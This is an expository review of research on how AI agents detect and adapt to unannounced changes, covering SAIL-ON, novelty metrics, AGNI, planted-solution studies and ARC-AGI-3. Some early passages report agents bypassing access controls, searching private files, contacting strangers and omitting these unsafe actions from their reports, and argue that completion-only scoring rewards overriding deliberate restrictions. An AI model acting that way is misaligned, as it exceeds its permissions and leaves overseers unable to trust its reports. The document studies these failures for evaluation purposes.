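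| Agent's response | If the cause is a fault | If it is a boundary | Score for completion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores access and finishes | Useful repair | Breach | Pass |
| Reports the problem and waits | Delay | Correct | Fail |

A test that scores only completion gives the same result whether the agent overrides a restriction that is a fault or one that is a deliberate boundary. Suppose that 95 per cent of read-only directories are faults. Overriding the restriction gains 10 points if it is a fault and loses 300 if it is a boundary, while asking first loses 2 points but always leads to the right choice. On average, overriding then scores −5.5 points and asking scores 7.5. But if every obstacle in the agent's training was a fault, it would value overriding at 10 points and asking at 8. It would learn to override, because its training included no case where overriding was a mistake.

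*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) measured how language-model agents respond to ordinary errors, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a website that limits requests. Nobody was trying to trick the agents. In 64.9 per cent of 2,000 runs with such errors, the agent took at least one action that the researchers rated unsafe at medium or high severity. These actions included going through unrelated private files, getting around access controls and contacting strangers. The agents left about half of the unsafe actions out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same assessment method found only one action of that severity.

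In an early trial, a missing web page led an agent to collect a researcher's other files from the internet. One of them contained dangerous questions from a well-known safety test, and the AI provider blocked the account. Campus security eventually became involved.

Exploration was part of the problem. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than other runs with errors. This is only a correlation, but it fits with runs in which each failed workaround led to a bolder one. More reasoning effort didn't reduce the rate of unsafe behaviour. Five of the thirteen kinds of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, though the evidence on models other than GPT-5 comes from fewer runs. Jha and colleagues considered ending a run once it exceeded a set number of steps. In a preliminary analysis, they found that this prevented harm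 but made the agents much less useful, since many long runs are legitimate attempts to recover.

Checking an agent's finished work doesn't reliably reveal unsafe behaviour. *AgentS4D* (2026) examined 4,461 unsafe runs by agents working with files and tools. In 818 of them, the delivered result contained no evidence of the unsafe behaviour, and the agent completed the task in 810 of those.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) recommends that benchmarks reward coding agents for halting or reporting uncertainty instead of pretending to have succeeded. An agent would then no longer lose marks for leaving a protected directory alone. But if halting always earned full marks, an agent could do well by giving up at errors it should fix. A test would need to include both errors the agent should fix and restrictions it should respect, and give it either enough evidence to tell them apart or someone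 to ask.

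## Testing agents on changes their designers have not seen

A designer who tests an agent on a locked crafting table has already thought of locks. The designer may have given the agent a sensor or an adjustable number that happens to help, even without writing a rule about locks. HYDRA's pogo-stick test, for example, changed how many logs a tree yields, which was one of the four numbers HYDRA could edit. A good result on such a test is evidence that the agent can handle a change its designer foresaw, but much weaker evidence that it can handle changes nobody foresaw.

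In the call for proposals that launched its open-world program, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA objected that researchers were inventing the novelties on which they tested their own solutions. SAIL-ON assigned inventing the novelties and developing the solutions to different people.

### The SAIL-ON program

DARPA expected the armed forces to use AI widely and to meet surprises constantly. It argued that earlier methods had not coped with surprises, because expert systems were brittle and needed expensive updates whenever the world changed, and game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned from enormous numbers of games whose rules never changed. The program aimed to find principles for describing and measuring novelty, build agents that act well when they meet it, and test those agents in several domains, including a military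 one. DARPA planned one 18-month phase and two 12-month phases, and the program ran from 2019 to 2023.

Holder and colleagues, who include the program's manager, report that DARPA chose ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. Each evaluation team took a game or task that existing AI could already handle and wrote software to change it. DARPA preferred software that produced unpredictable changes to software that picked changes from a long list. A "firewall" kept the test changes from the agent designers, and each agent had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one game.

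The evaluators and the agent teams were never completely separate. Both helped maintain the program's list of novelty types, and the evaluators gave the teams some examples to practise on. So the designers knew what kinds of change to expect, though not which ones would appear.

The interactive domains were Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and ViZDoom, a shooting game. In the perceptual domains, agents labelled images or human activities. *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (Baker, 2020) gives two of the Monopoly team's ideas. Players might be able to build houses before owning a whole colour group, or the game might stop after 100 turns instead of running until all but one player are bankrupt. Either change alters the best strategy but not the look of the board. By the end of the program, each agent had to handle all eight novelty types in three domains and the military domain.

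*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest military test, Scenario Zero. An agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store near two missile launchers. The agent succeeds when the missiles have their usual range. When the range increases, the launchers shoot the jet down, and an agent that isn't built for novelty keeps sending aircraft that are shot down in the same way.

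An agent scores 1 for destroying the store, 0.5 for aborting the mission and 0 for losing an aircraft. The half point is sensible because it rewards an agent for recognizing that it should stop, which game scores do not do. But the scoring table lists the novelty as detected whenever the agent wins or aborts, and as undetected whenever it fails. This misclassifies an agent that wins by luck or one that notices the longer range too late. Chadwick and colleagues also excluded changes that would make the mission easier, so their test had no equivalent of the unopened chest.

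### One trial

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a pogo-stick agent on locked crafting tables, with a key hidden in the field. A trial of fifty games might go like this:

1. Before the trial, the agent learns the normal game or its designers program it to play. So does a baseline agent, which plays well but has no means of handling novelty.
2. Both play twelve normal games. After each one, the agent under test reports whether it believes the world has changed.
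3. At game 13 the evaluator locks every table, without announcing it, and keeps them locked for the rest of the trial.
4. Both agents play the remaining 38 games. The baseline usually gets worse and stays worse. The other agent should report the change and recover.
5. The evaluator resets the agent, so that it remembers nothing of the locks, and starts another trial with the change at a different point.

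Scoring the reports takes some care. An agent that announces a change after every game, from the first onwards, is right 38 times out of 50. That is an accuracy of 76 per cent for an agent that has detected nothing. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on normal and changed games, still gives it 50 per cent. Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, therefore judge each trial as a whole. In the version that SAIL-ON used, there are three measures:

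- Correctly detected trials: the share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it happens and never before.
- False positives: the share of trials in which the agent reports a change before there is one.
- Delay: the average number of changed games that pass before the agent reports the change, counting only correctly detected trials.

If the agent first reports the locks after game 15, the trial counts as correct, with a delay of two games. If it also raised an alarm after game 4, the trial counts as a false positive, however accurate its later reports are. This strict rule can turn a small error rate per game into a large one per trial. Goel and colleagues ran one version of their agent on three trials with no novelty. It raised false alarms in three of the 150 games, which made two of the three trials false positives.

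The delay can also mislead on its own. An agent that reports only the most obvious changes will seem very quick, because trials where it misses the change don't count towards its average.

### Two ratios for recovery

SAIL-ON measured recovery against the baseline in two ways, which Holder and colleagues call novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI):

```
NRP = agent's performance after the change
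      / baseline's performance before it

PTI = agent's performance after the change
      / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)
```

NRP compares the agent's performance after the change with the baseline's performance before it, and is 1 if they are equal. PTI compares the agent and the baseline after the change, and is 0.5 if they do equally well. The table applies both measures to three invented cases.

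| | Baseline before | Baseline after | Agent after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recovers most of the loss | 80% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Both agents collapse | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| The change makes the game easier | 80% | 95% | 95% | 1.19 | 0.50 |

The top two rows have the same PTI, although one agent wins most of its games and the other loses nine in ten. Only their NRP scores show the difference. The agent in the bottom row has an excellent NRP, but its PTI shows that it did no better than the baseline. If neither the agent nor the baseline wins any games after the change, PTI is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

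Neither ratio includes the agent's own performance before the change. An agent that won 60 per cent of its games with or without the locks would get the same 0.75 as one that fell from 90 per cent to 20 and then recovered enough to average 60 over the changed games. To help distinguish such agents, Holder and colleagues also calculate both ratios for the first tenth of the changed games, and PTI for the last tenth.

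The formula for NRP also differs between papers, so their scores may not be comparable. Pinto and colleagues divide the agent's later performance by that figure plus the baseline's earlier performance. In the first case this gives 60 / (80 + 60), or 0.43, whereas SAIL-ON's final version gives 0.75.

### Noticing and coping come apart

Goel and colleagues tested their pogo-stick agent on 288 novelties, each in three trials of fifty games. An evaluation team ran the trials and hid some of the changes from the designers. These are the basic agent's results for five of the ten categories, with NRP as a percentage.

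| What changed | Trials correctly detected | NRP | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 96% | 96% | 83% |
| Other actors' actions | 61% | 103% | 94% |
| Other actors' goals | 70% | 99% | 81% |
| Relations | 96% | 71% | 48% |
| Environment | 92% | 44% | 41% |

The agent was worst at detecting changes in other actors' actions, but missing them did not hurt its performance. It detected nearly all the environment changes and still failed at most of the tasks. In one of the changes to goals, a rival began to mine diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent. The agent never detected this change but still got its share, because its planner happened to put diamonds first too.

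A version with an extra component for modelling other actors did detect this change, and responded by deliberately going for the diamonds. The version that combined that component with RAPid-Learn had the highest detection rate (89 per cent of trials), but it also showed the misdirected exploration described earlier and completed the fewest tasks.

These averages are a poorer measure of how agents handle concealed changes than they seem, because the designers knew 216 of the 288 changes during development. If the basic agent completed 70 per cent of its tasks with the known changes, its overall average of 64.4 per cent would mean that it completed only about 48 per cent with the concealed ones.

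Goel and colleagues report results on known and concealed changes separately for one component, a detector that looks for unfamiliar images. With its alarm threshold set on known novelties, the detector wrongly flagged 19 per cent of normal games. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 30 per cent in an outside team's tests. Goel and colleagues suggest that these tests contained more normal scenes of a kind the detector had rarely processed. The detector also caught 85 per cent of the real novelties in the outside tests, compared with 67 per cent of the known ones, so the concealed objects were not harder to detect. In the full trials, it had a false alarm rate of 34 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the basic agent's logical rules.

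In *Science Birds Novelty*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues report on the 2021 Angry Birds contest, in which six agents from different teams faced six changes that the agents' designers had not seen. One change added an egg that took 10,000 points off the score if a bird hit it, and another flipped the whole game upside down.

| Agent | Trials correctly detected | Average games to detect | Total score in changed games |
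|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 49.7 million |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 41.2 million |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 37.8 million |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 36.2 million |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 28.4 million |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 19.5 million |

OpenMIND won the prize for detection but came fifth in the game. BamBirds detected almost nothing, yet in the game it nearly matched HYDRA, which detected the most. This partly reflects ordinary skill, since BamBirds had won the standard contest in 2019. The total scores also don't show how much each agent's performance dropped after the change. The table therefore isn't a clean measure of adaptation, but it does show that an agent can rank very differently on detection and on playing the game.

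The detection column also deserves some suspicion. Each trial had up to ten normal games followed by forty changed ones. If every number of normal games from zero to ten is equally likely, an agent that ignores the game and raises an alarm at random after one game in twenty will give its first alarm among the changed games in 68 per cent of trials, the same as OpenMIND's result. Only the delay distinguishes the two agents, because the random one would need about 14 games on average and OpenMIND needed 1.5.

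Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report in *OpenMIND* that false alarms helped their detection score because the tests contained so much novelty. When they removed a partly random detector from the Angry Birds version, its false positives and correctly detected trials both fell.

OpenMIND responds to novelty with simple edits to its planning model and goals. If one block never breaks, it stops trying to break it. If an unfamiliar object might be in the way, it tries removing the object. If the game hasn't ended but there are no targets, it shoots at anything. Some new options aren't worth using. In one pogo-stick variant, an axe reduces the effort of cutting trees, but making one takes more effort than it can save in one game, so the agent should use an axe it already has but not make one. Musliner and colleagues conclude that such general tactics often work without any explanation of what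 changed. They add that a little randomness in the agent's behaviour would get it past some obstacles it hasn't detected.

### People and agents on the same puzzles

*NovPhy* compares agents with 47 adults, none of them experienced at Angry Birds, on the same kind of puzzles. Each person was given ten trials, with up to four normal tasks and then four changed ones. The eleven agents had up to forty normal tasks and then forty changed ones. The table shows the average pass rate on the last two tasks for people and the last twenty for agents, when they had had time to adapt.

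| What changed | People | Best of eleven agents |
|---|---|---|
| An object has a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| An updraft becomes stronger | 78% | 63% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| The slingshot is on the other side | 97% | 0% |
| Gravity is upside down | 92% | 3% |
| The updraft becomes a downdraft | 78% | 54% |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 29% |

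Two agents beat people at the magnetic puzzles, but they had ten times as many tasks to learn from, and after four tasks they were still behind people. The agent that scored 3 per cent with gravity reversed fired at random. The best learning agents failed with gravity reversed and with the slingshot moved because they aimed with a trajectory calculator that the researchers had supplied for normal conditions. They could learn which targets to choose but not how to change the calculator.

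People also detected the change in 96 per cent of trials, usually in the first changed task. Of the agents that had to detect changes themselves, the best did so in about 45 per cent of trials. The researchers told the learning agents when the change began, so these agents' pass rates measure adaptation but not detection.

The gap in detection is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since the agents' longer trials gave them more chances to raise a false alarm. A detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per task would raise no false alarms on the normal tasks in about 88 per cent of the human trials but only 41 per cent of the agents' trials. People also had a lifetime's experience of wind and falling objects, whereas the learning agents had trained on one kind of puzzle. Even so, people managed to deal with upside-down gravity in four attempts, which none of the agents did in forty.

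### What the program's leaders learned

Looking back in 2025, Holder and colleagues write that performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents were resilient because the way they worked didn't depend on what had changed. Holder and colleagues also found that characterizing a change did little to help agents adapt to it. Even so, Loyall and colleagues report that Coltrane characterized some novelties accurately in an external evaluation.

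A good score after a change is therefore not evidence that the agent has recognized a gap in its own model. The agent that mined diamonds first had an outdated model of its rival and still did well. The environment changes also showed that an agent can correctly detect a change without being able to use what it has noticed.

Detection still matters, but comparisons between categories mix the value of noticing a change with the difficulty of the change, and an obvious change can also be hard to handle. A fairer comparison holds the change fixed, as Coltrane's Monopoly tests did. Detection helped in those tests, though mainly with two large changes. In some of the *NovPhy* puzzles, people who took longer to notice the change also did worse, although people adapted to one subtle change equally well whether or not they noticed it.

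Missing a change also had minor consequences in the tests. An agent lost some points, and then the evaluator reset the game. A robot that ought to stop or ask for help can't rely on resilience in the same way, because it has to detect a possible problem before it will do either. An agent can also do harm if it detects a change but explains it wrongly. Baker reports an example from Mayank Kejriwal, who led the Monopoly team. During the pandemic, a retailer's security program correctly detected a change when orders for toilet paper surged, but it treated the surge as a cyber-attack and blocked the customers.

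The results on self-recognition also call for caution because the agents were prompted to check for a change. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know there will be only one change in a trial, and the agents have to give a verdict after every game. A household robot is not asked after each errand whether its model of the house is still right. Most of the puzzles also made the change hard to ignore. In *NovPhy*, the old solution always stops working, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes detection trivial in principle, since an agent only has to notice that it has started to fail. The results are therefore little evidence of whether agents would detect omissions that never cause a failure, such as the ruined carpet.

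The leaders also concluded that nobody had found a way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. This had been an explicit goal in 2019, when DARPA wanted measures of novelty that matched how difficult the novelty was for AI systems. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) describes an attempt to predict how hard domains and novelties would be by estimating their complexity. It separates the parts of a domain that depend on the agent from those that don't.

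Scenario Zero shows that the difficulty of a change depends heavily on the agent. Chadwick and colleagues give missile ranges of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres as easy, medium and hard versions of the same change. All three are equally easy for a jet whose route never comes within 70 kilometres of a launcher, but all three may be fatal for one that has to pass at 45 kilometres.

Without a scale of difficulty, an agent's average score over many novelties depends heavily on which ones the evaluators included. Goel and colleagues' basic agent completed 94 per cent of its tasks when the change was to other actors' actions, and 41 per cent when it was to the environment. A claim that an agent "handles novelty 64 per cent of the time" therefore means very little without a list of the novelties tested.

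### Who can check a hidden test

If the evaluators hide the novelties and the method of generating them, peer reviewers can't easily verify the results. A reviewer can't tell whether a change was trivial, made the task impossible, or closely resembled an example the designers already had. Holder and colleagues accept this drawback, and the leaders still consider the separation between evaluators and designers essential.

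They seem right about that, since otherwise designers would again test their agents on changes they chose themselves. The two demands are also easier to reconcile over time, because evaluators can publish the changes after each round of tests if they write new ones for the next. Published scores should at least separate known changes from concealed ones, which can be done without revealing the concealed changes. Goel and colleagues' overall averages would be much more informative if they were split this way.

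Boult and colleagues make the more basic criticism that any generator of novelties is itself a closed world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes GNOME, a simulator in which the teams that build the agents are independent of the team that injects the novelties. GNOME can make many kinds of change, including new objects, attributes and representations, but only to Monopoly. Holder and colleagues concede the point, writing that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered".

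The tests are still useful despite this criticism, but it limits what they can establish. If an agent fails to handle a concealed change to a board game, its owners have good reason to doubt that it will handle the messier changes it will meet elsewhere. Success is much weaker evidence, because the tests cover only the kinds of change that the simulator can produce.

Simulators sometimes produce changes that nobody designed. Musliner and colleagues list "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" among their lessons. To the agent, a bug is no different from a designed change such as a locked table, because both violate its model. But if the bug appears during the normal games and the agent reports it, the scoring rules count the report as a false positive.

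## How language-model agents handle unannounced changes

A language-model agent has no written planning model like HYDRA's, in which designers can read how many logs the agent expects from a tree. Instead, the language model repeatedly writes a command, receives whatever the computer prints, and writes the next command. Its assumptions about the computer are somewhere in the network's weights, where nobody can look them up.

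A language-model agent's assumptions show in what it does. If it saves a file in the /workspace directory without checking permissions, its success depends on being able to write there. Singh and colleagues therefore define an assumption as a condition that a successful run depended on and that the task's instructions didn't guarantee. This definition avoids the question of what the agent believes, since a run can depend on a condition the agent never considered.

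### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh and colleagues built a pipeline called AGNI that finds such assumptions and breaks them one at a time. Its tasks are jobs at a command line. In one of them, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it with the server. GPT-5.5 does all the work in the pipeline:

1. It attempts the original task eight times. If every attempt fails, AGNI drops the task.
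2. It reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, with evidence for each. In this case, the runs start the server with `nohup`, a standard utility for keeping a program running.
3. It proposes a change that breaks one assumption and edits the environment to match. Here it installs a fake `nohup` that refuses to start the server. The instructions and the grading rules stay the same.
4. It writes an adapted solution. AGNI keeps the change only if this solution passes and the original one fails.
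5. It attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must pass, every passing attempt must deal with the change, and none may cheat the grader.

The last two steps rule out changes that make the task impossible and changes that make no difference. Outsiders couldn't check whether SAIL-ON's concealed tests included such changes. The steps also remove every change that GPT-5.5 failed to overcome in eight attempts, so the hardest changes are missing. Every change in AGNI must stop the old solution from working, so AGNI, like the military test, has no equivalent of the unopened chest.

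The changes were based on GPT-5.5's usual behaviour, but they nearly always affected the other models too. On each of the three sets of tasks, every model used the altered component in more than 90 per cent of its runs.

### What the changes cost

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, with five attempts at each version. Average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on tasks from Endless Terminals, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on TB-Lite, and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. The drop on Terminal-Bench 2 is the smallest partly because the models had the lowest success rate on its original tasks. It is also the smallest as a share of the original success rate, at 29 per cent, compared with 37 per cent on Endless Terminals and 41 per cent on TB-Lite.

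These are the results for Endless Terminals:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 63% |

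GPT-5.4-mini does better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scores 12 points lower than they do on the changed ones. The ranking of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reverses. Someone choosing an agent by its score on the original tasks could therefore pick the one that does worse when the computer isn't set up as expected.

In a third version of each task, the instructions stated what had changed but not what to do about it. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent for individual models. GPT-4 likewise regained most of its lost score in the altered survival game once it had the true rules. So most of the loss seems to come from having to find out what has changed, although an agent with advance notice also avoids wasting commands on the old method.

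### Recognizing a change without revising the plan

An agent can notice that something is wrong without finding out what has changed. A judge based on GPT-5.5 reviewed every run on the changed Endless Terminals tasks and marked which of three stages the agent reached. An agent recognized the change if it treated some output as unexpected, diagnosed it if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and revised its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle.

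| Share of runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognized changes about equally often, but Grok-4.20's rate fell 25 points between recognition and diagnosis and another 8 before revision. Two runs by GPT-OSS-120B illustrate the difference. The agent had to create one file for each of three software releases in a table, and AGNI had repeated the table's header halfway down. Both runs first produced four files. In one, the agent read the table, found the second header and started again. In the other, it blamed a blank line, tried to delete a file under the wrong name, saw that four files remained, and declared the task complete.

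Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe a similar separation between monitoring and control. A language model may carry a signal that its work is unreliable without using it to choose its next action.

AGNI's results suggest that diagnosing a change helps agents adapt to it, whereas SAIL-ON's leaders had found that characterizing a change did little to help. GPT-5.5 passed 96 per cent of the time when it diagnosed a change before revising its strategy, and 68 per cent when it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20 the figures were 64 and 20 per cent. Some of the difference may arise only because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to overcome.

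The comparison between the two models is weaker than it looks in the table. GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran with its reasoning mode off. Effort can make a large difference, as when GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5 per cent at low effort to 61.9 per cent at high effort, though Kimi-2.6 did best at medium. The judge also assessed runs by the same model it was built on, and it had access to whether each run had passed.

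The definition of revision is also a problem, because it counts only new methods that worked. An agent that tried three sensible alternatives without success would count as not having revised. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41 per cent of its runs, against 10 per cent for GPT-5.5, so the definition doesn't explain the whole difference between them. But these figures don't show how much of the difference would remain if both models ran with the same effort.

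Each model failed to recognize the change in about a fifth of its runs. Some of AGNI's changes produce no error message. In one task, the agent counts the log-file lines that contain the word ERROR, and the changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zeros were suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and reported zero errors. In another task, it built a login service and confirmed that the file existed, but finished without starting the service, which would have crashed.

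### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to adapt. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the task, then tested the model on held-out tasks from Endless Terminals.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary tasks, and predicting the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% |
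| Each task in its original and a changed version | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, labelling the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training mostly taught the model to do the original tasks, and the gap between the two columns grew from 29 to 46 points. Replacing half the training tasks with changed versions of the other half improved adaptation much more, without reducing ordinary performance. In the last row, the model also had to label every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

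Rewarding the labels themselves worked less well. One scheme rewarded new fixes after a failure and steps labelled as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures soon followed by such a step rose from 31.5 to 88.2 per cent, but success on changed tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 per cent, and the share of commands that failed more than doubled. The scheme rewarded patterns in the commands without checking whether a diagnosis was correct.

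The held-out tasks were new to the model, but their changes came from the same pipeline as those in the training tasks. On TB-Lite, whose original tasks come from another source, training on paired versions raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. The model also learns to try to overcome every obstacle, which is wrong if an administrator put the obstacle there deliberately.

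### An answer left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task in a language-model agent's environment without mentioning it. The solution was similar to the chest that the pogo-stick agents never opened.

In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, two sets of programming and computing tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs through simulated apps, it was a command documented as returning "the complete solution to this task". Engländer and colleagues counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's output, and how often the agent then did anything with it, such as opening the file.

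| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw / used | SWE-bench: saw / used | AppWorld: saw / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

The agents needed the planted solutions. Without one, gpt-oss-120b passed 44.5 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and with one it still passed only 55.9 per cent.

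Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. But the agents may instead leave the planted answer alone because they treat using it as cheating, which developers try to train language models not to do.

Some of the evidence does not distinguish between these explanations. When instructed to find the file and run it, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95 per cent of attempts. This shows that the model could use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission to do so.

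Engländer and colleagues used a language model to classify the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting of the solution. It never found an agent that suspected a trap, and at most 4.9 per cent stated a preference for their own approach. In most cases the agent didn't mention the solution. There was no category for agents that considered the solution improper, though an agent that wrote this down would probably have been classified as preferring its own approach. Written objections of this kind therefore seem rare, but the results can't rule out a habit of avoidance, learned in training, that never appears in the written reasoning.

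Two other results are stronger evidence against the honesty explanation. When the file was called README.md, which doesn't look like an answer key in a directory listing, gpt-oss-120b used it 37.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as it used solution.sh. The standard instructions for the Terminal-Bench runs already told the agent to investigate every file it discovered, so it had permission to open the file, but in most runs it didn't.

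Inattention is thus the better explanation on Terminal-Bench. A neutral prompt to reflect, given when the file appeared, raised use of the file from 37 to 53 per cent, and raising reasoning effort from low to high increased it from 11 to 37 per cent. The explanation is less clear for AppWorld, where Engländer and colleagues didn't try an innocent-sounding name and more reasoning hardly helped. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed `solution` among the available apps, then moved on to the phone contacts.

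Of the prompts that Engländer and colleagues tried on Terminal-Bench, the ones that made agents most curious also gave the best ordinary performance. They report this for settings in general, but it doesn't hold for tools. Adding a file-editing tool made agents more successful on SWE-bench but less likely to use the planted solution. They suggest that an agent with a dedicated tool goes straight to using it. This is often efficient, but it may be one reason the agents don't look around.

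### Whether varied behaviour is curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to the word on other grounds. One of them is Schmidhuber, whose early curious agents had the problem with the noisy television. They argue that language-model agents explore only by chance. During a task the model's weights don't change, so an agent that tries ten different ideas is drawing ten samples from the same fixed predictor. To count as curious, they say, an agent has to meet four conditions:

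- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve because of what it observes during the task.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps what it has learned after the observations have dropped out of its context, the limited text it can work with at one time.

A fifth condition, for open-ended research, is that the agent decides for itself what to investigate. In the paper's example, an agent studying a new material meets this condition if it keeps rival hypotheses, works out what each predicts, and runs the experiment that best separates them, but not if it tests varied guesses in arbitrary order. The crafting agent would be comparing rival hypotheses in this way if it tried the same materials at a second table.

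The main objection is that a language model does learn within a task. Its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its context, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but they argue that it fails the third, because the task determines what the agent does next, and the fourth, because the context eventually fills up.

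The fourth condition is fairly easy to meet, since they accept written notes as a form of memory. The argument then depends on whether agents ever act in order to learn. In the successful run with the blocked `nohup`, GPT-5.4-mini responded to the problem by first reading the server's log. This step couldn't start the server and was useful only for finding the cause. It looks like acting to learn, but the aim of finishing the task explains it equally well.

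Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing for curiosity by offering an agent several actions that are about equally useful for the task, then checking whether it prefers the most informative one and whether that preference disappears when its curiosity signal is turned off. This works for a system with a separate curiosity signal, but a language model has no such signal to turn off. For systems like this, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is much weaker than their claim that current agents don't explore curiously. They also cite Engländer and colleagues' planted solutions as evidence that agents don't improve their predictions from what they observe, but that study measured whether agents used a file, not whether they could predict anything.

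### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests exploration more directly. The agent plays unfamiliar games on a coloured grid without being told the rules, controls or goal. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, the agent gets full credit for a level if it finishes in no more actions than first-time human players, less credit if it needs more actions, and none if it doesn't finish.

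When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model, including Grok-4.20, scored below 1 per cent, R&D World reports. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 30.2 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2.

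Part of the rise comes from the harness, the software that controls what the model receives and remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came with an adapter.

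The early scores may also understate how well models could discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as text, keeping the logic as close as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. It had scored close to zero on the original benchmark, so some of its trouble was probably with the grids.

GPT-6 Astra's results are evidence that not all such agents explore by chance. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote programs that modelled each game, and in one game it checked its predictions against what happened. This comes close to meeting the first two conditions set out by Amayuelas and colleagues, and the agent's saved notes and programs help with the fourth.

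Efficiency doesn't prove that an agent experiments well, though, because a lucky or well-informed guess is efficient too. The Decoder describes tests of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replies that they don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

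An agent can also finish a level without having the right rule. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of a much smaller model from the Qwen family, points out that more than one explanation can still fit after the agent succeeds. The agent may then carry the wrong one into the next level, where new objects and constraints appear.

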